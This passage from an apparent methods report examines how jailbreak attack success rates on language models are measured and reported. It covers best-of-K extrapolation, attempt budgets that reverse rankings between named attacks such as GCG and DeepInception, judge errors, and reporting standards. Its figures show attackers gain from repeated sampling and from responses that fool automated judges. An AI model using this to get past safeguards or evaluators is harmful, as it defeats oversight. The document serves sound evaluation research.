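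A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into the formula for a single goal, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It gives a goal with no successes in 100 responses a zero chance of ever succeeding. But a goal with a 0.5% chance of success per response has about a 61% chance of no successes in 100 responses, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

The average error makes SABER look slightly better than it is, because the reference rate was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations, which limited how far off the predictions were likely to be. In the other six, the mean error was about 2.5 points for SABER and 17 for the simpler method. SABER's largest error was six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the reference rate was 88.6%.

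The ranking of two attacks also reversed as the number of attempts grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the *HarmBench* classifier as judge, the fitted curves imply a one-shot success rate of about 27% for an attack called ADV-LLM and 15% for text augmentation. By 15 attempts, text augmentation was ahead, and at 1,000 it led by 93% to 75%. Its *α* was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so ten times as many attempts would leave about 43% of the remaining goals unbroken for text augmentation and about 69% for ADV-LLM.

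The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, attacks on unusually many goals succeeded almost always or almost never. The basic model also implies that attacks on every goal will eventually succeed, which may be false if a filter always blocks some requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues describe an extension in which attacks on a share of goals never succeed, so the rate levels off below 100%. They add that SABER underestimates more often than it overestimates.

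SABER also assumes that attempts on the same goal are independent, so it doesn't suit attacks that learn from earlier failures. The evidence for it is limited to one benchmark and extrapolations of about tenfold. The fitted values apply only to the goals, attack, target model and judge that produced them.

### How rearranging attempts reversed a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their attempt budgets. Under the original settings, DeepInception had one response per goal and a success rate of 32%, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and reached 64%. When DeepInception was given five responses and the rewriting attack was limited to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

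With 50 goals, the choice of goals is unlikely to explain gaps this large, and the new rates are roughly what extra attempts would produce. If all goals were equally hard, five independent attempts with a 32% chance each would succeed at least once for 85% of goals. The figure would be lower if some goals were harder than others, so 66% is plausible. Five independent searches that each succeed 16% of the time would give about 58%, close to the original 64% for rewriting.

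The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of responses from the effect of how the attack uses them. Cutting the rewriting attack to five responses also cut its starting points from five to one, and a single search may get stuck on an unpromising version of the request. Running all five searches for one round each would also have given five responses, but perhaps a different success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran each arrangement once, on one model, with a judge that nobody had validated for this purpose. The result shows that the ranking depends on the arrangement, but it doesn't show which attack is better in general.

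It also matters whether a paper counts all the responses an attack draws or only those it submits for the final verdict. The original rewriting attack drew up to 25 responses per goal, but the researchers selected a result only from the last response of each of the five searches. A paper could describe this as a budget of 25 or as a best-of-5 rate.

### How extra attempts add false successes

More attempts also give an imperfect judge more chances to report a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge mistakes 1% of harmless responses for successes, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 39.5% of goals with 50 attempts. With 392 attempts, the figure would be 98%, the same as for an attack that really works on 1% of attempts and is scored by a perfect judge, so the success rate alone can't distinguish the two.

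The judge's errors would build up more slowly if they were correlated, but choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses that mislead the judge. Researchers who validate a judge on randomly chosen responses may therefore overestimate its precision on the selected ones.

This also limits what SABER can predict. Feng, Liu and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as the truth, so even an accurate forecast of the best-of-1,000 rate predicts only the share of goals the judge would label as successes. If a judge's mistakes were independent, a false positive rate of only 0.1% would produce at least one false success on about 63% of goals after 1,000 attempts at each.

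Some attacks use a judge to decide when to stop, as PAIR does in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. If the judge wrongly marks a response as a success, the search ends before it has found a real one. Rescoring the saved responses with a better judge may therefore understate what the attack could have achieved with its full budget.

### Different quantities under the same name

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the name "Top-1" for different success rates. Some count a goal as achieved if any of several prompt templates works on it. Another paper calculates a success rate for each template and reports the highest. If two templates each work on a different half of 100 goals, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

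Testing the best template on goals that the researchers didn't use to choose it avoids the selection bias described earlier.

Different attacks may be tested on different goals. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of harmfulness scores taken from inside a model, tested each attack on 200, 100 or 50 goals. With Llama Guard as the judge, the plain requests used for GCG succeeded 11% of the time and those used for AutoDAN 5%. The paper therefore recommends comparing each attack with its own plain requests, not with the other attacks.

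Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully solve this problem. Raising the rate from 11% to 40% and raising it from 5% to 34% are both gains of 29 points, but one list of requests may contain more that are nearly impossible. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* also kept the winning response from the search for some attacks and generated a new one for others. A response selected by a search is more likely to be harmful than a new response to the same prompt, so these rates aren't equivalent even when the goals are.

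Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a benchmark may contain easy requests about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. A higher success rate for adult content may reflect only the choice of requests. If both groups were random samples of real user requests, the comparison would at least describe the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

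### Matching responses or matching cost

Two attacks given the same number of responses can use very different amounts of computation. In the main study by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG and DeepInception each had one final response per goal. DeepInception used a fixed template, while GCG ran 250 search steps with 512 candidates each, or about 128,000 candidates per goal. Counting only the target model's responses also leaves out the additional models that other attacks use to write prompts and judge responses.

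Comparing methods at equal computing time or money includes this work, but it can reverse the ranking. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40% of attempts and costs 50 cents per attempt, while repeating the plain request succeeds on 2% and costs one cent. If all goals are equally hard and the judge is perfect, two attempts per goal succeed on 64% of goals for A and 4% for the plain request. With a budget of one dollar per goal, A still gets two attempts, but the plain request gets 100 and succeeds on 87% of goals.

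Whether to compare attacks at the same number of responses or the same total cost depends on who is likely to use them and how. A company that limits requests per account mainly needs to know what an attacker can achieve with a given number of responses. Someone who runs an open model on their own computers faces no such limit, so total cost matters more. Unlike response counts, though, cost comparisons go out of date as prices and hardware change.

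An attacker who draws 100 responses has to recognise the useful one, which may be hard if the answer requires expert knowledge. A best-of-100 rate describes an attacker who always recognises it without effort. But an attacker may also reuse one prompt for many requests, which can reduce the effort per goal. The reduction depends on how often the prompt works on new requests, and a test that runs a separate search for every goal doesn't measure this.

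Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording each kind of cost separately and plotting success against the budget. For independent attempts, such a curve needs no new experiments if the researchers have saved every verdict. If *c* of the *n* saved responses to a goal were successful, the chance that a random selection of *K* contains at least one of them is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}$$

Mark Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed this estimate for tests of computer code. For example, a goal with two successes in 100 responses has a best-of-10 chance of about 19%. Averaging these chances over all goals gives one point on the curve. The formula works only up to the number of saved responses. For more attempts, researchers need a model such as SABER. If an attack learns from its failures, they can instead keep the attempts in their original order and count how many goals had succeeded by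 each one.

Plotting the curves of two attacks together shows whether the choice of budget matters. If one attack is clearly ahead at every budget a real attacker might have, a paper can call it stronger without specifying a number of attempts. If the curves cross, as they did for ADV-LLM and text augmentation, the paper has to state the budget at which one attack is stronger.

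## What reporting standards ask for and what they would fix

Several organisations have published rules or templates for reporting tests of AI models. Most cover details that would help readers interpret an attack success rate, such as the settings, the number of tests or the uncertainty. However, the one set of rules that many attack papers have to follow does not cover whether anyone checked the judge.

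### Who issued the standards and whom they bind

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, requires a completed checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. The checklist includes questions about error bars and code. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and a short justification. A "no" with a good reason is generally not grounds for rejection, so authors don't have to provide error bars or code.

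The other standards are voluntary. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside organisations that run automated tests of language models. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members (nine countries and the European Union). *Best Practice* excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, which are the subject of attack papers, but most of its advice applies to them equally well.

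*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a blog post by ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, in a series by members of the same network. It covers all kinds of tests, including jailbreaks.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, and it too leaves out adversarial tests. The standard assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was.

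*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) describes software that gathers published results into common records and shows readers which details are missing, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The software doesn't assign grades or set a pass mark.

The only template specific to attacks is one researcher's proposal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists 22 fields that a company should complete when it tests a model's safeguards and finds no harmful responses.

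AI companies face a somewhat stronger rule in Europe. The Network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with EU law, but it does not apply to academic papers.

### Judges, uncertainty, attempts and code

The table compares what the six standards require. They differ most on the judge.

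| Standard | Judge | Uncertainty | Attempts | Code and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | No specific question | Error bars, intervals or tests for the main claims, or a reason for leaving them out | No specific question | Code, or a reason for leaving it out |
| Network | Validation against people on a representative sample | Standard errors or intervals, several trials per question | How results from several attempts are combined | Version numbers, settings, full logs |
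| ISED | Instructions, model version, extent of human checks | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | Whether the test represents one attempt or many | Equation or code for the score |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Model, grading process, any comparison with people or other judges | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs | Methods used to get the best performance | No item in the summary checklist |
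| Evaluation Cards (Ghosh and colleagues) | Judge settings, where available | None of the four warnings concerns sampling error | The scoring rule, such as success on the first attempt | Warnings about missing settings |
| Kaur | No field | Exact interval and one that allows for related prompts | What counts as one trial, responses per prompt | No field |

The Network's advice on judges is the most demanding. It suggests using several judges or sets of grading instructions, measuring how well they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference, the correction method described earlier. But it does not ask for separate error rates for each attack and target model, so a researcher could follow its advice and still not notice that a judge favours one attack.

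STREAM's summary checklist calls for a report to state whether anyone compared the automated judge with people or with other automated judges. This wording is weak because a company could apparently comply by stating that nobody had, or by comparing the judge with another that makes the same mistakes.

The NeurIPS checklist has a general question about language models that form an important part of a paper's method. This question might cover a prompted judge, but it asks only for a description. Researchers reporting an attack could truthfully answer "yes" to every relevant question without reading any of the attacked model's responses.

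The conference is more specific about uncertainty. It asks authors who include error bars to state what kind of variation the bars represent, how they were calculated and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper labels them. Authors should also avoid symmetric bars that extend below 0% or above 100%, a common problem with defences that block nearly every attack.

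The checklist gives excessive computation as an example of a good reason to leave out error bars. This makes sense if an error bar would require training a model several more times. It is a weak reason to omit them from an attack success rate, because researchers can calculate an interval that accounts for the choice of goals from the number of successes and the number of goals.

In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the post reports a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. A second set of 100 similar questions would produce a score with its own random error, so that score would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time. The post is therefore not quite right to describe the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions.

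Both the Network and ISED recognise that a best-of-K rate measures something different from a one-shot rate. The Network also wants evaluators to record which prompts and settings they tried and discarded, and to keep tuning questions separate from those used for the final result. An attack paper that followed this advice would avoid much of the bias from reporting only the best of many variants.

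### A template for attacks that fail

Kaur's template is based on a calculation of how much a test with no harmful responses should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and a test of 520 independent prompts finds none. The ratio of the probabilities of this result is

$$\frac{P(\text{no harm}\mid 0.5\%)}{P(\text{no harm}\mid 1\%)}=\left(\frac{0.995}{0.99}\right)^{520}\approx 14$$

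The result is about 14 times as likely if the model has the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence that it does. If the two rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, the ratio would be only 1.03, and the same test would provide almost no evidence. Kaur therefore argues that existing benchmarks can support useful claims about common failures but not about very rare ones.

For attacks that adapt to a model's responses, the template calls for the attack's success rate against both a model known to have the weakness and an acceptably safe one. If the two rates are 90% and 10%, a failed attack is nine times as likely with the safe model. If they are 90% and 85%, it is only 1.5 times as likely, because the attack usually succeeds against both. Reporting only the 90% rate would not distinguish these cases.

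Kaur also wants evaluators to state what they count as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and learns from each reply has run one trial, because the prompts depend on each other. Counting them as a hundred trials would make the expert's failure to break the model look far more reassuring than it is.

The lack of a field for the judge is a serious problem because, as Kaur acknowledges, the scoring rule determines the harm rate. The test on a model with a known weakness would partly make up for it. A judge that misses most harmful responses would give a low success rate on that model too, which should alert the evaluators. But this works only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both models.

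The template also reduces the sample size to account for several responses per prompt. A best-of-K rate has only one result per goal, so this reduction would understate its sample size.

Companies already have the counts the template requires, but several other fields need new work, contrary to Kaur's claim that companies already have all the data. To fill in those fields, a company would have to find or train a model with the weakness, run the attack on it, and test reworded prompts and unfamiliar attacks. Most academic groups could not do this for every paper.

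### What published reports leave out

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers. Across all nine, only one yes-or-no harm rate came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents explained how strongly results from related prompts or responses depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the details to separate work, so it is weak evidence about the exact extent of the problem.

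Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In a model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is about 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and Kaur notes that the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If a prompt counted whenever at least one response was worse than the refusal, the share of harmful responses could be between 0.2% and 1.2%.

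In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most benchmarks, two analysts scored the report independently, and then all three authors settled disagreements. The companies could object to the draft scores.

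Of the 23 criteria in the main count, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. For its best-documented benchmark, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. All three companies used the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only the other two gave human scores for comparison.

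The o3 report did not warn readers about its choice of test format, which affected what they could conclude. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's developer later recommended a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but Reed and colleagues argue that a warning would have helped readers.

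All three reports came out before the STREAM standard did, so these figures are not strictly a measure of compliance with it. The figures also cover only three companies and one season. Reed and colleagues think reports have generally become more detailed over time.

Ghosh and colleagues have a much larger corpus, with 101,955 results for 5,816 models, though the abstract gives a slightly lower total. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and score type. The cap on response length was missing in 95.6% of them and the temperature in 93.9%.

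Companies' own reports were the least complete. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside group had published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside groups reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for. The true share is probably higher, because the software found a matching record of background details for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may be in papers the software did not process.

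All this evidence concerns company reports and general benchmarks. No comparable survey is readily available for academic attack papers, or for how often their authors answer "no" to the questions on error bars and code. Even companies with unusually detailed reports omitted basic information, so voluntary standards alone would probably leave many gaps.

### A minimum report for an invented study

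Suppose the researchers in the invented study repeat it with 400 goals instead of 50. The judge counts 240 of the 400 responses, or 60%, as successful attacks. Three people then label a random 60 of those responses and a random 60 of the rest. By majority vote, they label 45 of the first group and 3 of the second as harmful.

The table shows what a minimum report on this study could contain. A paper that compares several attacks would need these entries for each one. A paper that claims an attack caused the harmful responses would also need them for requests without the attack.

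| Field | Entry | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Probability that one response to a request from the pool is harmful under the attached rule | Comparison with a best-of-K rate or a different definition of harm | A definition that misses what matters |
| Goals | 400 requests, drawn at random from a public pool of 20,000, no two from the same template | Goals that are related or were chosen for being easy | A pool that doesn't resemble real misuse |
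| Target model and date | Model file and checksum, chat template, system prompt, temperature 0.7, cap of 512 tokens, 3 to 5 March 2026 | Differences in setup between studies | Unannounced changes, if the model is closed |
| Attempt budget | One response per goal, no search | An unequal number of attempts | Unreported attempts during development |
| Judge | Model file, full instructions, temperature zero, cut-off for success | A different judge or cut-off in another study | Wrong verdicts |
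| Labelled sample | 45 of 60 passed and 3 of 60 rejected responses harmful, agreement between the three people | False and missed successes | Mistakes that the three people share |
| Counts | 240 of 400 passed, with a verdict for each goal | Wrong denominators, arithmetic errors | Entire runs that the authors left out |
| Interval | 47%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 55% | Differences that chance could explain | Bias in the goals or the human labels |
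| Code | Exact version, dependencies, command that produces the results | Differences between the paper and the experiment | Errors that nobody looks for |
| Saved responses | All 400 in full, available on request to other researchers | Judge errors, through new labels or another judge | What the model would do under other settings |

The estimate of 47% combines the judge's verdicts with the human labels:

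$$\hat p=0.60\times 0.75+0.40\times 0.05=0.47$$

Here 0.75 is the judge's precision, and 0.05 is the share of rejected responses that were harmful. The figures imply a true positive rate of about 96% (0.45/0.47) and a false positive rate of about 28% (0.15/0.53).

The standard error has three parts, which come from the labels of passed responses, the labels of rejected responses and the choice of goals:

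$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2\times 0.75\times 0.25}{60}+\frac{0.40^2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{60}+\frac{0.70^2\times 0.60\times 0.40}{400}}\approx 0.039$$

The 0.70 in the last term is the difference between 0.75 and 0.05. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 percentage points. If the paper had reported only the judge's 60%, the Wilson interval would have been 55% to 65%, well above the 47% estimate.

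The first term is by far the largest, so the researchers would gain most from labelling more of the passed responses. Labelling 90 passed and 30 rejected responses would reduce the margin from 7.7 to 7.1 points, with the same total of 120 labels.

Readers can find some errors only by comparing two fields. In the earlier example of a wrongly reported length cap, the report's settings would repeat the wrong figure, but the code would contain the right one. A reader could also spot the error in the saved responses, because none would be longer than the true cap.

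No field would reveal a complete run that the authors left out because its result was disappointing. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, would make such omissions easier to detect, and the Network calls it best practice. In the records of Ghosh and colleagues, however, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark.

### Objections to a minimum report

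Small groups may be unable to afford the extra work. In the invented study, three people each labeling 120 responses at one minute per response would need six hours in total, which would cost $165 at the hourly rate used earlier. This is modest for a single attack, but eight attacks on four models would cost about $5,300. The Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources must set priorities but does not say which items should come first.

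Researchers could reasonably start by reporting the counts, settings, judge instructions and attempt budget, which they already know, along with an ordinary confidence interval, which they can compute in minutes. Human labels should come next, at least for the comparison that supports the paper's main claim. Cleaning up code takes longer, but it saves time for everyone who later tries to run it.

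Authors may also fill in the fields without taking more care. For example, they could truthfully say that their code is available even if nobody else can run it. A request for a file of 400 verdicts is harder to satisfy superficially, because anyone can check that 240 of them are successes. Authors could still invent the verdicts, and others could detect this only by examining the responses or repeating the test.

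The objection about misuse applies to some reporting fields much more than others. ISED recommends sharing different amounts of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and with the model's developer. It recommends that evaluators withhold from the public anything that could help attackers, including parts of the scoring method and the test procedure. Authors could use such a broad exception to withhold too much, so they should explain each omission. The counts, error rates and interval in the invented report would not help an attacker.

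For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation examine the full material and publish a statement about it in the company's report. Readers would have to trust that organisation's judgement, but for a claim that could affect the release of a dangerous model, this is still better than having only the developer's word.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that a standard could entrench poor methods. A standard that named an official judge or required a particular correction might soon be out of date, because the *JailbreakBench* maintainers replaced their judge within a year and statisticians still disagree about how to correct for a judge's errors. ISED also warns that rigid standards could limit innovation or encourage people to game them.

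A standard can avoid much of this by requiring the data and leaving the choice of method open. For example, Kaur prescribes the Clopper-Pearson interval, which others consider unnecessarily wide, but the template also has a place for both counts, so readers can calculate a different interval. Similarly, saved responses and human labels would let researchers apply a better correction in five years.

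### What reviewers, funders and benchmark maintainers could enforce

Conferences already enforce some reporting rules strictly. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track require code for papers whose main contribution is a tool or other reusable software. Papers that introduce a dataset must include a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of the data. The organisers checked for these files after the deadline and rejected papers that clearly lacked one. Reviewers also receive an automatic report on whether links work and required details are present.

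The organisers could treat attack success rates in the same way. They could require a small file listing each goal, its verdict and the number of attempts, and software could check that the file matches the paper's reported rates. Reviewers would then have more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether the human labels cover the attacks the paper compares.

These stricter rules would apply to most attack papers only if the main track also adopted them. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) only encourages authors to submit code. It also expects anyone who exposes a security weakness to follow the affected company's disclosure procedure, so a rule on verdict files would need an exception for goals that authors cannot safely publish. Authors could replace the text of those goals with numbers.

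Reviewers could also stop accepting "too expensive" as a reason to omit a confidence interval that needs only two counts. They could ask for human labels whenever a paper's main claim depends on a difference between automated success rates. If there are none, they could ask for a weaker claim instead of rejecting the paper.

Funders could pay for labelling, independent reruns and code maintenance after a project ends. They could also make part of a grant conditional on depositing the verdicts and responses in a controlled archive. NeurIPS offers some recognition for this work by allowing reproducibility papers accepted by the journal *TMLR* to be presented at the conference.

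Benchmark maintainers can enforce reporting standards most directly, because they decide which results appear on a leaderboard. They could refuse entries that don't state an attempt budget or don't include every response, including the failed attempts behind a best-of-K rate. They could also keep some goals private, run each submitted attack on them, and have people label a random sample of the responses. If the judge's errors, measured against those labels, differed between two attacks, the maintainers could correct both success rates or list the attacks as tied.
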